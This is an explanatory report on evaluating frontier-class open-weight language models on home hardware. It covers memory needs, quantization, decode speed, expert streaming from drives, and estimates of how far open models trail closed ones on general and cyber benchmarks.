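# Measuring frontier-class AI on home hardware: what an independent researcher can and cannot establish

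## Open weights, home computers and evaluation rigs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies release these models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a commercial partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on a machine with enough memory. In autumn 2026 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with about 1.05 trillion parameters. It is frontier-class among open-weight models, meaning that its scores are close to the best of them. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), the team at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading such models, confirmed that it works on a single Apple desktop computer.

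Home hardware means a computer that one person can buy and run at home. Developers publish test scores for their own models, and independent researchers rerun those tests or devise others, both of capability (what a model can do) and of safety (how it behaves). For the strongest models, these researchers used to need a data centre or the developer's help for nearly all of this work. How much a desktop computer changes that depends on what hardware a model needs to run and on what goes into a score.

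### What it takes to run a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusted, and they make up nearly all of the download. To produce a token, the software passes the text so far through many layers of multiplication with these numbers, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

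A model's weights have to be stored where the processor can reach them quickly. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take 54 GB, which is more than any gaming graphics card can hold. At 4 bits, they take 13.5 GB, which several of these cards can each hold.

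Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits. In a simple version, the software takes a block of weights, finds the largest and divides the range into equal steps. If the steps run from −7 to 7, which 4 bits can encode, and the largest weight is 0.35, each step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 falls between steps 2 and 3, so the file stores a 2 and the running model uses 0.10. Every weight can be off by up to half a step, and one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for the whole block. Practical formats refine this method. The 8-bit edition of Qwen3.8-27B works in blocks of 128, and Qwen describes its test results as nearly identical to the original's.

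Real files are larger than the formula predicts because they also store the step sizes and usually keep some layers at higher precision. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts the 4-bit weights at around 17 GB.

Then there is the context. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle at once. For each token in the window the software stores intermediate results (keys and values) so that it need not compute them afresh at every step, and this key-value cache grows as the text does. The architecture that Qwen publishes for the 27-billion model allows a calculation. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache of this growing kind, each with 4 heads of 256 numbers for the keys and as many for the values. At 2 bytes a number:

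16 layers × 2 × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

Over the full window of 262,144 tokens, the cache takes 17 GB, as much as the compressed weights. Tom's Hardware could fit only about 112,000 tokens of context on cards with 24 GB, even after storing the cache at 8 bits. Cache size varies enormously between designs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much larger Chinese model, needs 890 bytes per token according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, so a million tokens of context would take less than 1 GB.

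Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to produce every token. Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which split much of the network into small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Using only a few experts at a time saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must be available. Even at 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 700 GB. MiniMax-M4 is nearly as large, with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026).

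A model runs in two phases, prefill and decode, which have different speed limits. During prefill the software processes many input tokens in parallel, and speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During decode it produces the output one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory for each token. The maximum decode speed is therefore roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights. With 17 GB of dense weights and a bandwidth of 273 GB a second, that is about 16 tokens a second. Some software exceeds this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. The two phases differ enough that DeepSeek (2026) designed V4.1 Flash to activate 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters for input and 16 billion for output.

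Decode matters most for reasoning models, which generate many reasoning tokens before they answer. Qwen3.8-27B does so by default, and for agent tasks Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response. Most test questions need far fewer, but even a one-letter answer can require thousands of tokens.

### What goes into a score

An evaluation gives a model a set of items, such as exam questions or tasks like fixing a bug in a program, and turns its responses into a number. A harness, the software that runs the test, presents the items and collects and scores the answers. It may score them with an answer key, a set of software tests or a second model acting as judge. Where a task takes many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A token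 budget caps how many tokens the model may use on one task before the attempt ends.

Changing any of these can change the score even when the weights stay the same. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen reports that its 27-billion-parameter model scores 65.7 without "CI" (presumably a code interpreter, a tool for running small programs) and 85.6 with it.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Qwen lists 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. According to the notes under the table, Qwen copied the officially reported score for Opus but corrected faulty tasks before running the other models, all through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, with a 256K-token context. The eight-point gap therefore reflects differences between the tests as well as the models,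 and nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributes. This makes it much less certain that a free download outperforms a closed model that led the field earlier in the year.

(Vocabulary is a nuisance here. Qwen calls Claude Code a harness; evaluators who keep the terms apart would call it a scaffold.)

A score applies to a specific combination of model, items, harness, scaffold, scorer and budget. For one of its in-house coding tests, Qwen specifies an average of three runs, an 8-hour time limit, a maximum of 32,768 output tokens and the sampling settings. A home researcher checking a published number must match such details or explain any differences, and some of these details are hardware requirements.

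### Four classes of machine

An ordinary gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of main memory and a graphics card with perhaps half that, which Spider's Web rightly calls too little for a model like Mistral Large 4. Researchers who run models at home tend to own machines with more memory. The cheapest upgrade is a graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of its own very fast memory. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* describes the current 32 GB card.

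The next class, shared-memory machines, has more memory but is slower. The main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) share one pool of memory, so the model can occupy most of it. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the DGX Spark has 128 GB, weighs 1.2 kg and runs from a 240-watt power supply. Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Max chip is also available with 128 GB, and its memory bandwidth of 614 GB a second is more than twice the Spark's. With the M5 Ultra chip, the Mac Studio is a workstation with up to 512 GB, as Apple (2026) announced in August. Fstoppers' *Apple's New Mac Studio Gets M5 Ultra, 512 GB of Memory* gives $5,499 as the starting price with that chip.

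An evaluation rig can be a server such as the DGX B300, which has eight GPUs, weighs 168 kg with its power supplies and draws 14.5 kW. NVIDIA writes its installation instructions for data centres. Few people own one, but a researcher can rent this kind of machine by the hour.

| Class | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Parameters that fit at 4 bits, weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 64 billion |
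| Shared-memory box | DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 256 billion |
| Workstation | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | about 1 trillion |
| Evaluation rig | DGX B300 | 2.1 to 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | over 4 trillion |

The figures in the last column are calculated and are too high for every machine, because the cache and the operating system also need memory. NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* claims support for models of up to 200 billion parameters on the DGX Spark, while the formula gives 256 billion. NVIDIA (2025) lists the server's memory as 2.1 TB in its datasheet and 2.3 TB in its documentation. Either is enough for the official 8-bit edition of Mistral Large 4, which takes a little over 1 TB.

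The bandwidth column understates the rig's advantage in testing. A home machine working on one question produces only one token each time it fetches the active weights. The rig can apply the weights it fetches to many test items at once, so its total output is far higher than its output on any one item. Home machines can batch work too, but each extra item needs its own cache, and they have little memory to spare.

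### Two routes to a model

A researcher with a modest budget can run open-weight models at home or call a hosted model from an ordinary computer. With a hosted model, the harness runs on a laptop and sends each item through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, while the model runs in someone else's data centre. Outsiders can use closed models only this way. Calling a hosted model is also the practical choice for open-weight models the size of Kimi K3, and the bill can be small.

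A researcher using a hosted model gives up control over what is being tested. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that from the 14th all requests for its model V4-Pro would go to V4.1 Flash until a successor appeared. A test of "deepseek-v4-pro" that ran from the 13th to the 15th would therefore have covered two models. Qwen plans a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B with built-in tools and a million-token context, neither of which the downloadable version has by default.

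Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner changes them, so the researcher can record exactly which file produced a result. The researcher can also keep test questions off other people's servers and inspect the model's internal values as it runs. But the download lacks whatever the developer has built around the model. Mistral warns that its API safeguards do not automatically carry over to people who host the weights themselves, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A refusal rate measured at home therefore describes the weights without any filters the company applies to its API, and for some purposes the rate measured over the API is more useful.

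### Running, running fast enough, and measuring the right thing

People often conflate three questions about frontier-class models on home computers: whether the model runs, whether it runs fast enough to complete a test, and whether the score applies to the model the developer released.

Getting a model to run has become surprisingly easy. Hobbyists have found that they can run a mixture-of-experts model too large for memory if the software fetches the experts for each token from the computer's solid-state drive. Willison (2026) collected examples in March: a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 running on a laptop-class chip with 128 GB of memory at about 1.7.

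At 1.7 tokens a second, though, hardly any test is feasible. A test of 200 questions with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each, which is not excessive for a reasoning model, requires 2 million tokens. Generating them would take more than 13 days without a pause, and a second run to see how much the score varies would take another 13. At the 15 tokens a second that Spider's Web reports for Mistral Large 4 on a 512 GB Mac, one run takes about 37 hours. Slow machines can also fail tasks by running out of time. Qwen's in-house coding test has an 8-hour limit, in which a machine at 1.7 tokens a second produces about 49,000 tokens. An agent that needs more fails the task, though the same weights might have passed it on a faster machine.

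A score measured at home may not describe the released model, however fast the machine. Neither the official 8-bit edition of Mistral Large 4 nor the 4-bit edition, at about 610 GB, fits in 512 GB. The Mac almost certainly ran one of the smaller conversions that volunteers made for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. The smallest takes 298 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. A low score from such a file could be due to the model or the compression, and a researcher cannot tell which without a controlled comparison. Developers and toolmakers also recommend some editions only under certain conditions. The *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* for vLLM, a widely used server program, recommends the 4-bit edition of an earlier Mistral model only for contexts under 64,000 tokens, and the 8-bit edition for up to 256,000.

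A shorter context window can make a home result differ from the published one even when compressing the model does no harm. Qwen obtained several of its coding scores with a window of 256K tokens. The owner of a 24 GB card can run the same model on the same tasks but has room for only about 112,000 tokens, so any task that needs the longer window will end differently.

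## How far models that run at home trail the frontier

The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer, and outsiders cannot download the best closed ones. A result obtained at home therefore describes a model some way behind the frontier. Several groups have measured this gap in months by finding when the best models, nearly always closed ones, reached the same score as a given open-weight model. Their estimates depend heavily on which open-weight models they count and which tests they use.

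### The lag on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first worked out which models fit in a graphics card's memory. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit files, plus 6.6 GiB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token context and 2 GiB for the software. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) That set the limit at about 27 billion parameters for a 24 GB card and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch then collected scores for the strongest models under the limit on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a broader exam; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that includes both; and LM Arena, which rates models by people's votes between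 pairs of answers.

For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the top scores of small open models over time and another to those of frontier models. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines. It was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the composite index and 12.4 on LM Arena. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75.

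Epoch warns that the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. Training a model on benchmark-like questions can raise its scores without improving it much at anything else. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, since voters there write their own prompts. But this is weak evidence, because Epoch says the ratings have limitations too, and those of small open models were rising faster than the frontier's, by 125 points a year against 80.

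Epoch sized the models at 4 bits but took their scores from leaderboards and developers, who presumably tested most of them at higher precision. If so, the estimated lag of 6 to 12 months applies to the models as released, and the 4-bit versions that run on a home graphics card might do worse.

The short context was also a problem. Epoch notes that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens of output, which would increase the cache to 15 GiB. With a cache that size, EXAONE 4.0 32B would need about 33 GiB, too much to fit on the card. Newer designs have largely solved this problem. Qwen3.8-27B, with its cache stored at 8 bits, needs less than a twentieth of the memory per token that Epoch assumed.

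Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject, lists several newer comparisons of open and closed models but no update to the one for gaming cards. The best substitute is to look at individual models, most obviously Qwen3.8-27B.

According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, Alibaba reports that the model scores 89.2 on GPQA Diamond and 73.0 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Alibaba also reports that the model beats Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, on all four benchmarks the two have in common. The highest GPQA Diamond score in Epoch's 2025 data was 87, for the closed model Grok 4 in July of that year. If the scores are comparable, Qwen's model trails the frontier by at most a little over a year on GPQA Diamond.

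But the figures may not be comparable. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* advises developers to treat Alibaba's figures as vendor claims until broader testing confirms them. A home researcher can do some of that testing.

### Open-weight models of any size

The shorter lags often reported in the news come from a comparison that includes open-weight models too large to run in any home. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

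For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and searched for the latest date when the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ECI each time. If the open model scored higher than a closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

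That rule favors open models. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points, which does not depend on the rule, averaged 8 (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points.

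Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Some of those models therefore never receive a score.

### Why the lag is longer on a desk

The models that keep the open-weight lag short have been growing. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Alibaba answered the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 by releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights alone would fill 1.2 TB, more than twice the memory of the largest Mac Studio. Someone with a gaming card runs the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the four-month figure doesn't measure how far that model trails the frontier.

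Epoch's 2026 data include at least one model of roughly the right size. Qwen 3.5 Flash is Alibaba's hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which would take about 19 GB at 4 bits. Its score can be set beside those of larger and older models:

| Model | Released | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 142.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | closed | 147.3 |
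| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open-weight, about 1 trillion parameters | 148.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | closed | 156.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model | 144.9 |

Closed models had passed the small Qwen model's score of 144.9 by April 2025 at the latest, so it was at least ten months behind when it came out. Kimi K2.5, released a month earlier, was closer to six months behind by the same method, since its score falls between those of o3 and GPT-5. These figures are rough. Epoch's confidence interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.0 to 151.4, which includes GPT-5's score, and a compressed copy on a gaming card might score lower than the hosted model. Still, a lag of about ten months is much closer to the 2025 estimate for gaming cards than to the four months for open models in general.

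### Buying a shorter lag

How far a home model trails the frontier depends partly on how much its owner spends. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it describes as the most capable open-weight model from the United States so far. Digital Trends reports that it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips and up to 512 GB of memory each.

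At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 816 GB, which fits in the pair but not in one machine. At 4 bits, they take 408 GB and would fit in one, with about 100 GB left for everything else. At 16 bits, they take 1.6 TB, which is too much for the pair. Digital Trends does not report the speed or the precision Meta used, so the demonstration does not show how closely the desktop copy matches the released model.

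The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch made its comparison. Two Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra start at about $11,000, and configuring each with 512 GB of memory costs more. For at least four times the money, the owner can run a model about twenty times as large as the largest Epoch thought would fit on the card. That probably reduces the lag by several months, but nobody can say how many until independent testers score the model. Meta's own evidence is a set of projects in which the model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app, and edited video clips in DaVinci Resolve.

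Even this purchase does not reach the top of the open-weight range. Kimi K3 would need 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

### Cyber tasks

A general index can hide differences between subjects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in hacking skill in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

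The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. This held at all four levels of difficulty.

The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill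 or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best.

Later results are slightly less favourable to open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber skill. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

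A model's lag can also vary by subject. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by the British and American institutes but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

### Public and private benchmarks

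All of these lags depend on how easily models can be prepared for the tests. An independent 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

The analysts set thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those crossings counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Thresholds that no open model has yet reached are excluded. The result therefore measures the lag only for gaps that open models have recently closed, and can't show how long today's closed models will stay ahead. The analysis used about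 110 crossings. Because few benchmarks test every important model, a language model first judged which crossings to accept, and the human analysts overruled it in some cases.

One explanation for the difference is contamination, where test questions or similar ones end up in the training data. Epoch suggests a related explanation, that open developers tune more aggressively for public benchmarks. If either is right, the private figure is more accurate.

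Other explanations also fit. Private and public benchmarks cover different subjects, and all three tests in the analysis's "reasoning" category, where open models were furthest behind, are private. Developers also supplied many of the scores on public tests such as MMLU, while a single outside party ran most of the private tests. Closed developers may have had some advantage on private tests, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty hosted copy of an open model would make it look worse.

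AISI's results partly test the last of these explanations. The institute ran its own cyber tasks and did not use the developers' services for the open models, yet it found a lag of only 4 to 7 months. Outside hosting and in-house tests evidently do not always produce a long lag. However, this result covers only cyber tasks and does not rule out the other explanations.

The direction of the result is believable, but the factor of two is much less so. A home researcher is well placed to narrow down that factor by writing new questions and running them on downloaded weights, which rules out both a faulty host and prior training on those exact questions. The researcher would still need to match the new questions to public ones in subject and difficulty, and check that compression has not lowered the score.

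### What a home result says about today's closed models

If a model on a desktop computer completes a difficult task under fair conditions, the best closed models can very probably complete it too, given similar tools and a similar token budget, because they passed the home model's general level months ago. There will be exceptions on single tasks, and a closed service may refuse or block the request, but success at home is still good evidence of the least that the best closed models can do.

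When a model run at home fails a task, the failure is evidence only about older frontier models. On a single gaming card, it suggests that frontier models could not do the task perhaps 6 to 12 months ago, or longer ago if the private benchmarks are the better guide. Frontier models can improve a lot in that time. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, released two months later, was still at the level of February's closed models. A researcher who tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that AI could not yet carry out some attack might already have been wrong about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

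The lag in months applies only to capability, not to behaviour. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for reference. That difference reflects choices by the developers, and there is no reason to think American models behaved like GLM-5.2 four or six months earlier. A researcher who measures a refusal rate at home needs separate evidence to draw any conclusion from it about a closed model, whatever that model's release date.

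For some questions, the lag behind the closed frontier doesn't matter. If a researcher wants to know what a person can do today with a private copy that no company monitors, a model that runs at home is the right one to test, and the result needs no correction.

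## Speed and memory tests: what runs and how long an evaluation takes

Decode takes up most of a test's running time, and measured decode speeds are often far below the maximum that memory bandwidth allows.

### The ceiling on decode speed

Decode can go no faster than the processor can read the active weights from memory, once for each token. For one answer at a time:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

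Memory bandwidth limits Qwen3.8-27B, with 17 GB of 4-bit weights, to about 106 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 (1.8 TB/s), 71 on a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra (1.2 TB/s) and 16 on a DGX Spark (273 GB/s). Tom's Hardware misprints the Spark's bandwidth as 27 GB/s in its September 2026 article testing the model. Its article *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* has the right figure.

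The ceiling drops as the context grows, because the processor also reads the key-value cache for each new token. With 32,000 tokens of context, Qwen3.8-27B's cache adds about 2.1 GB at 16-bit precision, which lowers the ceiling on the RTX 5090 to 94 tokens a second. A full context window would halve the original ceiling, but its cache would not fit on the card.

Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, can exceed the ceiling. Qwen3.8-27B has a small built-in module for this, called multi-token prediction (MTP).

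### What the same card does with different software

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and runs the model. On a single RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware got 20 tokens a second from the vLLM engine without MTP, less than a fifth of the ceiling. SGLang, another engine, was almost three times as fast on the same card. Memory bandwidth cannot explain the vLLM result, because even a file that filled the card's 32 GB would allow 56 tokens a second.

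The engines also differed in how much context they supported. The vLLM set-up stopped at 32,000 tokens and SGLang at 37,740, enough for most exam questions but far too little for the long reasoning that Qwen recommends allowing in agent tasks. A third engine, llama.cpp, accepted the full window but took roughly 30 minutes to produce its first token on long inputs. The RTX 4090 slowed down in the same way but the older RTX 3090 did not, so Tom's Hardware suspects a bug. With llama.cpp on long inputs, the DGX Spark often finished well before the RTX 5090, despite having less than a sixth of the bandwidth.

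A second RTX 5090 solved most of these problems. Each card held half the weights, and both read their halves at the same time, which doubled the ceiling to about 212 tokens a second. vLLM reached 70 to 80 tokens a second without MTP and 100 to 110 with it, and the full context window fit in memory. The whole computer would have cost over $13,000.

Later tests on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory show the same dependence on software. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*, an engine called TensorFold decoded GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from Z.ai, three times as fast on average as llama.cpp did on the same machine. The two engines also used different 4-bit files, so the choice of engine may not explain the whole difference.

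The same article compared the Mac with a Dell computer nearly identical to the DGX Spark by replaying recorded agent sessions with Qwen3.8-27B. The Mac has over four times the memory bandwidth but was only slightly more than twice as fast, because most of the work was prefill, where bandwidth matters less. The bandwidth ratio is a better guide to relative speed in tests with short questions and long answers. For an agent that rereads long files, prefill can take up much of the time. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to read the longest inputs in llama.cpp, while two linked Dell machines with a faster engine took under five.

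A researcher therefore cannot plan an evaluation from a specification sheet. Timing ten test questions on the actual machine takes about an hour and gives a much better estimate of the running time. The engine and its version also belong in the write-up, because an update can change the running time severalfold.

### Streaming experts from a drive

The ceiling assumes that the weights fit in memory. Colibri, a free inference engine by an engineer who publishes as JustVugg, runs mixture-of-experts models that are too large to fit. He wrote it on a laptop with 25 GB of memory to run GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters.

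GLM-5.2 has 78 layers. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, 75 of them contain 256 experts each, from which the model picks 8 for every token, as well as one shared expert that it always uses. At 4 bits an expert takes about 19 MB, as the engineer explained in the forum post that introduced the project (vforno, in *Show HN*). One token therefore needs 75 × 8 = 600 experts, or 11.4 GB. Colibri handles them as follows:

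1. At start-up it loads the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers and the shared experts, into memory. They take 9.9 GB. The other experts, about 370 GB in all, stay on the solid-state drive.
2. When a token reaches a layer with experts, a small network called the router scores all 256 and picks eight.
3. Colibri checks which of the eight are already in memory from earlier tokens. It starts computing with those and reads the missing ones from the drive at the same time.
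4. It combines the results, moves to the next layer and repeats steps 2 and 3. Once the space for a layer's experts is full, each new arrival replaces the one that has gone unused longest.
5. After the last layer the model outputs a token, and the process starts again from step 2. Colibri also keeps a record of which experts the owner's work uses most and holds those in memory, so it can get faster over many sessions.

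The speed formula still works if the drive is used in place of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* gives the laptop's drive speed as 1 GB a second. If all 600 experts come from the drive, the formula predicts 11.4 seconds per token, or 0.09 tokens a second, and the engineer measured 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second.

More memory raises speed because more experts stay loaded. JustVugg's *colibri* lists results from many users' machines, and Sleeping Robots' blog post *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes one in detail. With 100 GB of memory on a 128 GB desktop with a 3 GB/s drive, Colibri reached at best 0.42 tokens a second. About 69% of the experts it needed were already in memory. Waiting for the drive took 40% of the time and computing with the experts took 47%, so even an infinitely fast drive would have raised the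 speed only to about 0.7 tokens a second.

That result comes from an 18-token prompt and 24 tokens of output, which gave the engine little data for choosing which experts to keep. JustVugg reports 1.83 tokens a second after a warm-up, on the same processor with the same amount of memory. A fair estimate for GLM-5.2 on such a machine is 0.42 to 1.83 tokens a second.

Some reported speeds depend on shortcuts that change the model being tested. Sleeping Robots reached 0.42 tokens a second by skipping the experts to which the router gives the least weight. This cut the number of experts per token from about 576 to 331, but it also changed the calculation, so the model under test was no longer quite GLM-5.2. With every chosen expert included, the speed was about 0.3. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) reports that Dan Woods ran a 397-billion-parameter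 Qwen model on a 48 GB MacBook at 5.5 tokens a second, partly by using 4 experts per token instead of the usual 10. Woods later switched from 2-bit to 4-bit experts because the 2-bit ones broke the model's use of tools, and the speed was then 4.36. A home researcher should turn such shortcuts off, or at least report them with the score.

Speculative decoding, which usually speeds up a single answer, slowed Colibri from 0.42 to 0.29 tokens per second. Each drafted token needs its own experts, which raised the number of experts per token to about 914.

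The largest models can also run by reading weights from the drive, but slowly. JustVugg lists Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, at about 9.4 seconds per token from a drive that reads 6.3 GB a second. A model runs much faster if its weights fit in the graphics card and main memory together. On a computer with a 24 GB card and 62 GB of main memory, JustVugg measured about 56 tokens a second for a 2-bit edition of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with half the model on the card and no reads from the drive during decode.

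### A 320-billion-parameter model on one DGX Spark

GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, is about the largest model that a single DGX Spark can hold. *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* (Morishige, 2026) describes a test in August, four days after the model's release. The weights take 642 GB at 16 bits and 109 GB in a 2-bit version. With a context of 65,536 tokens, the 2-bit version filled 110 of the 121 GiB that the Spark makes available. A 3-bit version also loaded, but it left only 1 GiB free and ran more slowly.

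The 2-bit edition of GLM-5.3-Flash produced 17.7 tokens a second when generating a single answer. The model uses 18 billion parameters per token, and the file averages 2.7 bits per parameter, so the processor reads about 6.1 GB per token, which limits speed to about 45 tokens a second. The real limit is probably lower, because such files usually store the most heavily used parts at higher precision. A 1-bit edition was 14% smaller but only 5% faster.

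Morishige then had the machine write several answers at once. It produced a total of 27 tokens a second with two answers, 46 with four and 64 with eight. With eight, each answer grew at only 8.4 tokens a second, less than half the speed of an answer written alone.

This is batching, which raises total speed because the processor can use each weight it reads for several texts. In a dense model the texts share every weight, so total speed rises almost in proportion to the number of texts until arithmetic or cache memory becomes the limit. A mixture-of-experts model gains less because different texts use different experts. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 8 of 288 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If these were selected at random, eight texts would need about 58 different experts, out of a maximum of 64, so they would share very few. The 3.6-fold gain on the Spark probably comes mostly from the parts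 of the model that every token uses and from fixed delays that the eight answers share.

Batching speeds up an evaluation because all the questions are available at the start, none depends on the answer to another, and the researcher cares only about when the last one finishes. An evaluation can therefore use the total speed of 64 tokens a second, except on agent tasks with a time limit. Batching does little for someone chatting with a model, who is waiting for one answer and gets at most 17.7 tokens a second.

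Speculative decoding can also slow down batched generation. With an early version of MTP support, Morishige generated code 33% faster when producing one answer at a time. When producing eight at once, it cut total speed from 41 to 24 tokens a second, and then the program crashed. Later versions may do better, but a researcher should measure speed at the batch size the test will use.

### How long a test takes

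For one answer at a time, the running time is:

time = questions × (input tokens ÷ prefill speed + output tokens ÷ decode speed)

For a batch, the total speeds replace the single ones. With short questions the prefill term is small enough to ignore.

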